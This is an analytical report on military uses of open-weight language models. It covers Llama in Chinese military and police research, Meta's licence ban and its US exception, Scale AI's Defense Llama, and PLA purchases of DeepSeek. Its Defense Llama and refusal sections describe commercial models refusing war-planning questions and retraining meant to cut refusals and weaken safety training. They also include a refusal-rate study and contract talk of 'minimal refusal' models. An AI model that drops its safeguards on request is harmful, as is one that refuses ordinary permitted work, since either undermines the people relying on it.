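Armed forces train commanders in simulations where software controls many of the troops and vehicles. These computer-generated forces typically follow rules written in advance, such as one telling a unit to withdraw under heavy fire. Writing the rules is slow, and trainees may learn to predict them. The PLA is interested in improving such simulations, and Pomfret and Pang mention an April 2024 commentary in the state-run PLA Daily on how AI could help develop combat simulation and make training more efficient.

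Li Guangyun, Chen Delei and Yuan Yafei, researchers at an institute under the arms maker NORINCO, addressed the problem in a conference paper that August. As Cheung describes their proposal, a language model such as Llama 2 would again work at two levels. It would process information about the environment to help simulated forces choose actions that suit their mission. It would also supply varied behaviour scripts so that units could coordinate and respond to terrain, threats and enemy movements. In this second role, the model mainly produces text that other software then has to carry out.

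It is unclear how much of this NORINCO built. The paper includes a diagram of a loop for training Llama 2 70B, the 70-billion-parameter version. Cheung also writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback has improved language models' decisions in simulated exercises, but he cites both the NORINCO paper and a general survey of military models for this. He gives no test scores or comparison with forces that follow ordinary rules. The firmest conclusion is that the researchers designed a training method and proposed a use for it. They may also have trained a model, but the diagram doesn't establish that.

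The proposal was at least practical. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is a lot for a small drone but easy to house in a training centre. Speed also matters less there, particularly if the model writes its scripts before the exercise begins.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University in Beijing later built something similar. In *融合大语言模型技术的飞机编队行为智能建模* ("Intelligent modelling of aircraft formation behaviour with large language models"), they used prompts to turn descriptions of tactics into formal state machines, which list the situations a unit can be in and the conditions for moving between them. A search program then matched each situation to a suitable action. The researchers tested the method in simulated combat between aircraft formations and concluded that it could produce behaviour models quickly. It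 also produces a set of rules that an instructor can inspect before any trainee faces them.

Neither project shows that the simulated enemy would behave like a real one. Commanders who practise against an unrealistic opponent may learn the wrong lessons, however varied its behaviour. False information can make this worse. Antipov warns that a model could invent bases, units or troop movements, and that analysts could load them into a simulation, which would then calculate an enemy's strength from forces that do not exist.

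### Police reports in Yueqing and elsewhere

The policing work consists mainly of two articles from 2024. Xu Weijun, Deng Hongfei and Jia Yaofeng wrote about large models in "smart policing" for the June issue of *China Security and Protection*. In August, Cheng Shi and Ye Chunyang wrote in the journal of Zhejiang Police College about AI in the police force of Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

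Cheung says that a Llama-based model could pull the important facts out of reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, leaving officers more time for emergencies. An officer can check this clerical work against the original report. The articles also raise the more ambitious possibility of using the model to draw on social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to help police decide where to act first. Mistakes there would be harder to catch, because police who find some crime in places the model picked out will not know whether they would have found as much elsewhere.

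Accounts differ on how far police use of Llama went. The heading above Cheung's discussion describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing, but Cheung writes below it that they could help "in theory" and that their implementation was "currently being studied" in Yueqing. Pomfret and Pang write that a June paper, probably the one by Xu, Deng and Jia, described how Llama "had been used" to process data and improve police decisions. Neither account gives an error rate or the number of officers involved. There may have been a trial, but the evidence does not show routine use.

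The evidence of deployment is clearer for another Zhejiang force. The provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2025) reported that police in Lishui had developed a large model called 法眼金睛 as part of a reform of how they handle cases. The average time per case fell by 20%, which the newspaper credited to the reform as a whole, so the model's share is unknown. The model has no known connection to Llama.

### Whether it had to be Llama

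Police could have replaced Llama most easily. At Zhejiang Police College, Zhang, Gao and Ding classified police incident reports with a system built around BERT, a 2018 Google language model far smaller than Llama (*Alarm Text Classification based on BERT-DPCNN*). Wen Fei (文飞, 2024) compared ways of classifying Chinese text in *传统与大模型并举* ("Traditional methods alongside large models"). Wen found that large pretrained models, among which Wen counts BERT, generally cut error rates by more than 10%, but that older methods were still useful.

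BERT is not designed to write summaries, but Chinese models could do that. *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* (2025) ("Exploring large language models in military information services") used ChatGLM2-6B, from Tsinghua University, to help soldiers turn military material into news items and official documents. The study's dataset had just over 500 examples. Llama was a rather odd choice for work on Chinese documents. For the complaint that it was trained on too little Chinese, Cheung cites *艾武大模型+* ("Aiwu Large Model+") by Cui, Gao and colleagues, who were developing a command assistant at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force.

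NORINCO needed a model that could follow instructions and write usable scripts. By the time of its conference paper, Alibaba had released a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, about the same size as the Llama model in the diagram.

Replacing Llama in the jamming system would have taken more work. The system's agent had presumably learned to act on Llama's decisions, so the researchers would have had to repeat at least some of the training and all of the tests. But the design doesn't depend on Llama in particular. Chinese researchers have since given language models similar roles. *A2C-LLM* (2026) combines a language model with reinforcement learning to allocate targets among a swarm of drones. *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author from AVIC's Chengdu manufacturing company, places one between a pilot and several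 drones.

The jamming team probably could not have used a closed American model, because the team's training data, according to The Decoder, included classified combat logs and weapons inventories. Most of these records were in Chinese, so a Chinese open-weight model would have suited the team better than Llama. Llama probably appealed to researchers in 2023 and early 2024 because it was well known and plenty of free software and advice was available for it. Without Llama, these projects would have taken somewhat longer, but probably none would have been abandoned.

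It is not known whether the same researchers later switched to Chinese models. None of the three groups is known to have published a new version of its system on a Chinese model, but this is only weak evidence that they did not switch, since defense researchers do not publish everything. Others in the same company did turn to Chinese models. SOFX's *China Uses DeepSeek AI to Advance Warplane Development, Says Report* (2025) relays an account of such work at AVIC's Shenyang institute, where the designer Wang Yongqing's team had studied how language models could help solve engineering problems.

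## Meta's ban on military use and its exception for the United States

Meta banned military use in the first LLaMA licence and repeated the ban for each later generation, so the makers of ChatBIT and the AVIC jamming system violated its terms whichever Llama model they used. On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It kept the ban in the text but exempted these users from it.

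### What the terms forbade

In February 2023, Meta released the original LLaMA for non-commercial research only. Section 2(a) of the *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* prohibits using the software for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology", or for surveillance, "including any research or development relating to surveillance". The bans also cover modified versions of the software and any data it produces. A university team that built a military chatbot on LLaMA for a paper would have broken the licence even if it made no money and never deployed the chatbot.

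Meta began to allow commercial use with Llama 2, in July 2023, and moved the forbidden uses into a separate acceptable use policy. The *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) makes compliance with that policy a condition of using the model. Clause 2(a) of the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also bans use for anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting American weapons and related technical data.

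The clause belongs to a list of activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The list counts military use itself as one of these activities, which weakens the argument a contractor could make that summarising repair manuals is allowed because it presents no such risk. Meyer read the clause as a ban on military applications in general. Meta evidently read it broadly too, because otherwise it would not have needed to approve low-risk uses such as aircraft maintenance.

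The terms became looser for police. Llama 2's policy has no general ban on surveillance, but it prohibits users from collecting or inferring sensitive personal information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". For the police in Yueqing, those laws would be largely Chinese.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the military clause, changing only the model's name. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, keeps the clause, adds a reference to two American laws against biological and chemical weapons, and forbids users to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The first LLaMA licence had a similar rule, which Meta left out of the policies for Llama 2 and Llama 3. A military team that trains a Llama 4 model to stop refusing questions about targeting therefore breaks both the military clause and the rule on safety measures, unless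 Meta has given it permission.

ChatBIT was probably built on the original LLaMA, which Meta released before it had written an acceptable use policy. If so, Meta's statement to Reuters that PLA use broke that policy is slightly inaccurate, but Meta had not authorized military use under either licence.

### What a licence can do after a download

Someone who breaks the conditions of a Meta licence may be infringing Meta's copyright and, if they agreed to the terms, is also breaking a contract. Meta wrote both early licences to bind all users, though a court might doubt that someone with a leaked copy had agreed to the terms.

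A copyright claim doesn't depend on agreement to a licence, but copyright may not protect weights, because a training program, rather than a human author, determines the numbers. It was also unclear whether the first licence covered weights, since Meta defined the software as programs, algorithms and code without mentioning them. Meta explicitly listed "trained model weights" in the Llama 2 licence.

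Meta's remedies for a breach are modest. The first licence ends automatically. Under the Llama 2 licence, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then "delete and cease use" of the model. Disputes under both licences go to courts in California, where Meta could seek an order to stop the use, or damages, though it would have trouble proving what it had lost on a model it gave away.

This procedure fails at every step against the PLA. Meta would first have to learn of the breach, but it confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what users put into a downloaded model or get out of it. It has an email address for reporting violations, which is only useful if somebody outside the project knows about the violation. Meta would then need a defendant, and foreign states and their armed forces are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. It could try suing a university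 instead, but would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment against work done for China's own military. Even if the court did so, nobody could check that every copy had been deleted, and any remaining copy would still run after the licence ended.

Many developers also try to enforce their policies through preference training, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). The risks Meta named for Llama 2 included terrorism, trafficking, self-harm and bad medical advice. Ordinary army staff work resembles none of these, so Llama 2 would probably have helped with most of it even before a military team retrained it.

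Chinese researchers could ignore the ban and even publish their results, but it was a real obstacle for American defense companies. An American contractor's offices and bank accounts are within reach of the California courts, and its lawyers usually read a licence before its engineers install anything. An employee or a competitor can report it to Meta. If Meta then ended the licence, the contractor might have to remove Llama from a system it had already delivered to the Pentagon. The mention of ITAR also matters because much of the contractor's work on weapons is subject to those rules.

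### The announcement of 4 November 2024

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in the blog post *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to private companies supporting them.

Clegg named 14 companies. Six do a great deal of defense or intelligence work (Anduril, Booz Allen, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI). Six sell cloud computing, databases or other software (Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake). The other two, Accenture Federal Services and Deloitte, are consultancies.

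The examples range from office work to something close to combat. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on secure clouds for sensitive data, and IBM was bringing it to national security agencies' own data centres. Scale AI, which was about to launch a product called Defense Llama, was fine-tuning the model for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg also said language models could help with logistics, cyber defense and tracking terrorist financing.

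Lockheed Martin engineers had put Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of the company's data on its own premises. Lockheed Martin (2024) reported that more than 40,000 of its American employees were already using the tool. It listed the tool's uses as writing code, analysing data and improving business processes.

Much of Clegg's post concerns China, which was investing heavily in its own open models. He expected one open standard for AI models to emerge worldwide, as Linux and Android did for operating systems, "whether the United States engages or not". If American models became the standard, they would be used in technology, manufacturing and finance around the world, which Clegg thought would serve American security and the wider democratic world. He thought government adoption would help make them the standard.

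### Permission without a change of text

Clegg did not mention the acceptable use policy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024), Meta had "granted approval" to more than a dozen agencies and contractors while the policy still forbade military use. Five months later, Meta put the same ban into the terms for Llama 4, and in August 2026 the Llama 3 policy on its website still contained it.

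The exception is therefore a set of permissions that Meta grants to particular users. Meta tells government agencies and their partners to contact it about uses the policy prohibits, and it decides each case separately. A contractor that Clegg did not name probably has to ask for permission, although his opening sentence could be read as covering every company that supports an American agency.

This arrangement gives Meta more control than a new clause would have. Meta can approve maintenance but refuse targeting, or approve one country but not another, without publishing a rule that others could invoke. The public cannot see any conditions Meta sets or tell whether it has ever refused an American agency.

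Clegg had promised support for America's "closest allies too", and Meta gave the same permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. These are all American allies or bodies made up largely of them, so Meta's rules on military use now follow American foreign policy quite closely.

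### The three days after the ChatBIT report

Reuters published its ChatBIT story on a Friday, and Clegg's post appeared the following Monday. The post looked like damage control. Members of Congress had attacked Meta over the weekend, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had called for export controls to keep American AI from China.

Meta almost certainly made the decision before the Reuters story was published. Two days earlier, on 30 October, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was working with the public sector to get Llama adopted across the US government. Lockheed Martin is also very unlikely to have put Llama into a tool with 40,000 users over the weekend between the story and Meta's announcement. Meyer likewise argued that the announcement involved too many partnerships to arrange in a couple of days.

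Clegg had made this argument even earlier. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reported that Meta had warned the Commerce Department against restricting open models, because foreign technology might then "become the global norm". Clegg said in an interview, "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others."

The Reuters story could have affected the date and wording of Meta's announcement, though there is no evidence that it changed the date. Reuters had asked Meta for comment before publishing, so Meta had more than three days' notice and could easily have brought the announcement forward if it was nearly finished. Meyer thought the post was partly motivated by the kind of reaction the Reuters story had provoked, which is plausible because Meta had been facing calls to restrict open models for months.

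### Arguments over the exception

The best argument for the exception is that the ban restrained only people who respect licences. ChatBIT's developers had ignored it, while American agencies and their contractors had to obey it, or at least worry about it, so it held back the armed forces of Meta's own country more than those of its main rival. Lifting the ban for the United States corrected this and gave the PLA nothing it did not already have.

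Llama also suited some of the work better than a closed model would have. Lockheed Martin wanted a tool that kept its data on its own premises, and agencies with classified documents have the same need. Many of the announced uses were clerical and hard to object to, such as helping a technician find the right page of a manual sooner.

Critics can reply that the exception undermined Meta's complaint about China. Meyer observed that the ChatBIT researchers had done roughly what Meta was now letting American contractors do, "only without its permission". Once Meta had approved military use for one side, its objection to ChatBIT was mainly about who was using the model rather than about military use itself. A company may reasonably prefer to help its own country's armed forces, but it can't easily present that preference as a general standard of responsible use.

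Reliability is a further worry. Meta warned in the first LLaMA licence that the software was not designed for situations where a failure could lead to serious injury, and that anyone who used it that way did so at their own risk. The later licences also provide the models "as is". Errors are more dangerous in military use than in business, because a wrong account of an adversary's weak points could get people killed. Clegg put the responsibility for ethical and lawful use on the countries that deploy the models, and referred to an international declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had joined. Meta announced no tests or limits for military versions.

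Clegg's argument about standards is weaker than the argument about fairness to American users. A country gains influence when others build on its technology, but not control over what they build. Linux, his own example, became a world standard, and later versions of Kylin, an operating system that began at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, are built on it. If Llama had become the standard too, the PLA would have had an even better-supported model to adapt.

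The exception also has little bearing on whether Meta should publish weights at all, because Meta could have kept a model closed, licensed it to the Pentagon and installed it on classified networks. Three days after Clegg's post, *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued for American open models against lawmakers who wanted to restrict them. That argument depends on the benefits of open release to everyone other than defense agencies.

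### From Llama to Muse

Llama gained acceptance in Washington over the following year. In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would build headsets together to show soldiers information about the battlefield, so Meta was now doing military work itself as well as permitting it. That September the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, approved Llama for use across the government. Because Llama was free, the agency did not have to negotiate a price and concentrated on checking that the model met federal requirements.

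Meta had always published the weights of its main Llama models, so the 2024 exception gave American agencies the best models Meta offered anyone. In April 2026, Meta introduced a new model family with *Introducing Muse Spark* but at first did not release the weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* describes withholding them as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic that Meta partly reversed after customers began to worry about the cost of closed models and want more control.

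Meta released Glimmer, its first open Muse model, on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters and was distilled from a larger Muse model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. In Saini (2026), *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Amanda Brock, head of the British industry group OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama" because it sets no commercial restrictions. Apache 2.0 also has no list of forbidden uses, so Glimmer's licence lacks the ban on military use that Meta kept in every version of Llama. A PLA institute that fine-tunes Glimmer for military work may run into American sanctions or export law, but it does not break the licence.

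Meta's strongest models remain closed. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and three days later it published the weights of an older model, Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms" and does not mention military use.

Safety is part of the reason for the split. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that Meta could not rule out that Wonder Full, without safeguards, would reach the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Meta can require these while it runs the service, but anyone with the weights could leave them out. Muse Spark Open instead received extra safety training,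 which fine-tuning can weaken. Meta found that this model met its thresholds for release.

Withholding Wonder keeps it from the PLA far more reliably than a license clause against military use could, at least until someone steals the weights. But the open model is a large step up from anything Chinese researchers had in 2024. It has 816 billion parameters, about 63 times as many as the LLaMA model behind ChatBIT, though it uses only 42 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 816 gigabytes. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, which would fit in any air-gapped office.

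Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang also expects developers in China to use the open model and regards foreign adoption as good. He was presumably thinking of civilian developers, but ChatBIT's lead author worked at a civilian university.

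## Defense Llama, Scale AI's model for the US military

Scale AI launched Defense Llama on 4 November 2024, the day Meta announced its exception for American defense work. Like ChatBIT, Defense Llama was a fine-tuned Llama model, but it had Meta's support and was used on classified networks. Scale, a San Francisco company best known for preparing training data for other AI developers, had worked for the Army and Air Force since 2020. Meta was an investor in Scale, and Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive at the time, now leads Meta's AI work.

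### How Scale built it and who used it

Scale trained Llama 3 further in two stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. According to Scale AI's launch announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), the training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and Pentagon policies on warfare and the ethical use of AI.

The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, set the model's tone. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* that officers have little confidence in a model that writes like social media. He said Scale wrote many examples that followed American intelligence agencies' existing style guides.

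Scale AI says the training data made the model's answers accurate, which is doubtful because fine-tuning is an unreliable way to add facts. Retrieval may have helped, since Defense Llama is available only inside Donovan, Scale's platform for government customers, where users can connect a model to their own documents.

Donovan runs on classified and air-gapped networks. On launch day Tadross said that some users in combatant commands could already use Defense Llama on certain networks, but he would not name the networks or the units. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. DefenseScoop described the use as partly experimental and partly operational. Scale suggested that planners could ask the model how an enemy might attack an American base and then work out how to counter it. Tadross expected such tools to let smaller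 headquarters staffs pull information together and decide faster.

### An unknown permission

DefenseScoop also reported that Scale had fine-tuned the model "over the last year". Llama 3 had been public only since April 2024, so the year probably included data collection or work on an earlier model, unless Meta gave Scale early access. Either way, the work began before Meta's public exception, and military users had the model by the day of the announcement.

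Meta's policy for Llama 3 banned military use throughout this period, so Scale needed special permission. It is not publicly known whether Scale had this permission from the start, or on what terms. Meta probably agreed in advance, because Scale described the model as a collaboration with Meta and defense experts, and its announcement included a statement of support from Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner. If so, Meta was making private exceptions to its policy before it announced a public one.

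### Why the civilian models refused

Defense Llama grew partly out of tests Scale ran with combatant commands and the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting. Tadross said commercial developers train their models not to answer questions about warfare, drug use or human trafficking, which makes sense for the general public. But the models still refused some questions about war planning after Scale installed them on secure networks for trained and approved officials.

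A model's safety training is stored in its weights, which do not change when the model is moved to a classified network, so it responds to an officer much as it would to a stranger asking the same question. Tadross imagined an officer in an exercise who would "slam the laptop closed" after the model answered, "You should seek a diplomatic solution". Scale therefore used its additional training to make the model refuse less often and to change its tone.

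Tadross demonstrated the result by comparing Defense Llama with another commercial model, which DefenseScoop did not name. He first asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer that mentioned the target's hardness, its distance from civilian buildings and the time available. The other model apologised and suggested looking elsewhere. Tadross then asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other model refused, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare, naval forces and other methods.

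The second refusal seems pointless, because newspapers have covered Iran's tactics for years. But Scale chose the questions and the competing model. The demonstration also can't show how much Scale's training contributed, since that would require a comparison with the ordinary Llama 3.

A later study suggests that the problem was real and varied greatly between models. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions to be realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal. The table gives the results for six of the models. A deflection is a vague reply or a change of subject. In the few remaining cases, the reply was blank or said that the model lacked information.

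| Model | Weights | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3% | 3.0% | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Closed | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Open | 28.5% | 6.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 2.9% | 0.3% | 96.7% |

These rates are much higher than a typical staff officer would see, because the veterans deliberately wrote questions that models tend to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable. They did not test Llama 3, the model Scale built on, so the study doesn't show how often it refuses.

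Still, the differences between models are too large to dismiss. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, answered American veterans' questions more often than any other public model in the test, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b almost never did. How much retraining a military team has to do therefore depends heavily on which model it downloads. Refusal rates did not depend on whether a model was open or closed.

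### The advertised advice on bombs

A picture on Scale's website showed an imaginary user asking Defense Llama which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The chatbot in the picture recommended three bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

The Intercept showed the exchange to munitions and targeting experts, who thought the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, said that the answer misidentified a warhead and that the United States has no 500-pound penetrating bomb. He also called it "worthless" to give such advice knowing only that the building was concrete. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be more dangerous for a non-specialist, who would be less likely to question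 its technical errors.

The experts objected to the question too. The user had asked only about JDAMs and insisted on the building's destruction, which ruled out the weapons that forces generally choose to limit damage nearby. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that the munition is only one of many factors in protecting civilians, and that a team of experts normally makes the final decision.

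Scale replied that it used the picture only to show that a customised model can respond to military questions. Its spokesperson, Heather Horniak, called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example from a website as the output of the deployed model. Scale then added the caption "for demo purposes only". It did not answer when The Intercept asked whether customers were using the model as the advertisement showed.

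Horniak was right that the experts had judged an advertisement, and the answer in the live demonstration at least mentioned the target's hardness and its distance from civilians. But Scale called the product accurate and apparently published the example without having a munitions expert check it.

The advertisement also shows why a low refusal rate is a poor measure of quality. A competent targeting officer would have questioned the request and asked about the building. The chatbot complied, which would count as a success in a test like FitzGerald and colleagues'. Training a model to refuse less could also make it less likely to point out that a question is badly framed.

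Bryant was sure that no American targeting unit used a language model like this to choose weapons. That may have been true in 2024, but the armed forces have since used language models for related work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

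### Evidence beyond the demonstrations

Nobody has published test results for Defense Llama. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, a later product page, mentions tests on benchmarks that Scale created for the Defense Department but gives no scores. In February 2024, Scale announced that the Pentagon's AI office had hired it to develop benchmark tests for military uses of language models. Scale was therefore helping to design the government's tests while building a model to sell to the government. The government may have its own results on classified networks, but outsiders have less evidence about Defense Llama's performance than about that of ChatBIT, whose makers at least reported how far it beat Vicuna.

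Other American developers have published measured results for their military models, and the US Army War College has tested general commercial ones. In 2026, panels of its military and civilian faculty gave the college's final oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, and no faculty member failed any of them. This result weakens the case for building a special model that knows doctrine. If commercial models already know enough to pass, the main reasons left to customise one may be to reduce its refusals and give it access to classified documents. However, an oral examination in strategy is very different from planning a strike, and a pass doesn't show how often a model would make a serious mistake.

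### The wording in OpenAI's contract

Makers of closed models were also trying to reduce refusals. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The following month, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of the contract papers through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

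An amended OpenAI contract, numbered P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", among other deliverables. The contract defines these as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's September 2026 article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

OpenAI said it had never agreed to this. According to the company, the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract leaves it out. The Pentagon said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

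There are reasons to doubt these denials. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document agreeing to P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the disputed phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that this version was not final. The government promised to supply the correct document but did not say when.

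The signatures are not conclusive, because the two sides may have exchanged several drafts under the same number. The Pentagon's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be accurate even if a superseded version had contained the phrase. OpenAI's denial is broader and would be false in that case. OpenAI does say, however, that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

It is also unclear how much the Pentagon wanted to remove. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean fewer refusals of the kind Tadross complained about. The released text does not list the requests the model should accept, and the government blacked out much of the document.

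OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) that it would not supply "guardrails off" models. It runs the models in the cloud and controls the safeguards around them, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. The models could still have a low refusal rate, answering most military questions while a classifier blocks a few uses. But the Pentagon has to ask OpenAI for changes, and OpenAI can say no. By contrast, once Scale had the Llama 3 weights, it could retrain the model itself, and Meta could object only through the licence.

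### Whether Defense Llama is still in use

Scale AI still offers Defense Llama, but there is no public evidence that anyone currently uses it. In October 2026, the company's *Donovan* page listed it as an existing model that customers could choose. Its sample screens showed newer, standard versions of Llama.

Scale's military business has grown. In March 2025 it won a contract for Thunderforge, a project to supply generative AI to the Indo-Pacific and European commands (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), the Pentagon raised a $100 million agreement with Scale to $500 million in May 2026. The work involves sifting data and assisting decisions, and Scale can do it with other companies' models.

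The armed forces also have stronger models to choose from. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

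Newer models have probably replaced Defense Llama in most places, though an isolated network could still be running it. Hisham Mohamed of Scale's public sector business wrote in November 2026 that models "are swapped every few months" (Mohamed, in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*). At that rate, agencies would have replaced a model from 2024 several times by now.

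## The PLA's purchases of DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models

In October 2024, weeks before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a Chinese military buyer issued a notice seeking a supplier to run GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network. The notice is one of several in a November 2026 report by two US House committees, which the Indian news agency IANS summarised in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). At least part of the PLA was therefore already seeking Chinese models when its use of Llama caused an uproar in Washington. Since then, the PLA has asked for DeepSeek most often.

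Most of the evidence for these purchases comes from procurement notices, which are published requests for bids. Anyone can download the models, so the PLA pays instead for servers, for software that includes a model, and for engineers to make everything work on a closed network.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

Some Chinese defense organisations were using other models before DeepSeek became famous. In August 2024, NORINCO researchers proposed using Llama 2 for simulated troops. Two months later, another NORINCO body applied for a patent on an intelligence model fine-tuned from ChatGLM, the chatbot version of GLM, according to Haver. It proposed training the model on intercepted signals, satellite data and reports from human sources, as well as public material. In 2023, DataExa, a contractor that claims several PLA theater commands as clients, offered Llama, BLOOM and ChatGLM on its platform.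 By September 2024, it was seeking a patent on a way to fine-tune Qwen for military use.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Haver's earliest procurement record naming DeepSeek is from February 2025. By late May, PLA and defense-industry records contained more than 150 references to the company, though some came from the same documents. Qwen and GLM appeared much less often.

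The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, reports that PLA researchers favor DeepSeek partly because it needs less computing power and runs on Huawei's chips, which reduces China's dependence on foreign suppliers. They also value control over the model, which Chinese officials call "algorithmic sovereignty". Llama offered neither advantage and handled Chinese poorly.

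The shift from Llama to DeepSeek probably looks sharper than it was, because the evidence that researchers used Llama comes from journal articles and patents, while most of the evidence on DeepSeek comes from procurement notices. The published reviews by Jamestown, Reuters and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe no notice in which a buyer asks for Llama by name. The PLA may never have bought Llama-based systems in any quantity.

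### What the reviews counted

Reuters published its own review at the same time as Jamestown's, drawing on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. The Taipei Times carried the results. CSET followed with two studies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined notices from 2023 and 2024, and *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) added later ones. Military purchasing was a side issue for the House committees. They were mainly investigating American companies that use Chinese models, as the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains.

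| Review | Records examined | Findings on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Haver, June 2025 | PLA and defense-industry procurement records up to late May 2025 | More than 150 references to DeepSeek, including repeats |
| Jamestown Foundation, October 2025 | Six months of PLA notices from 2025 | Dozens asked for tools based on DeepSeek |
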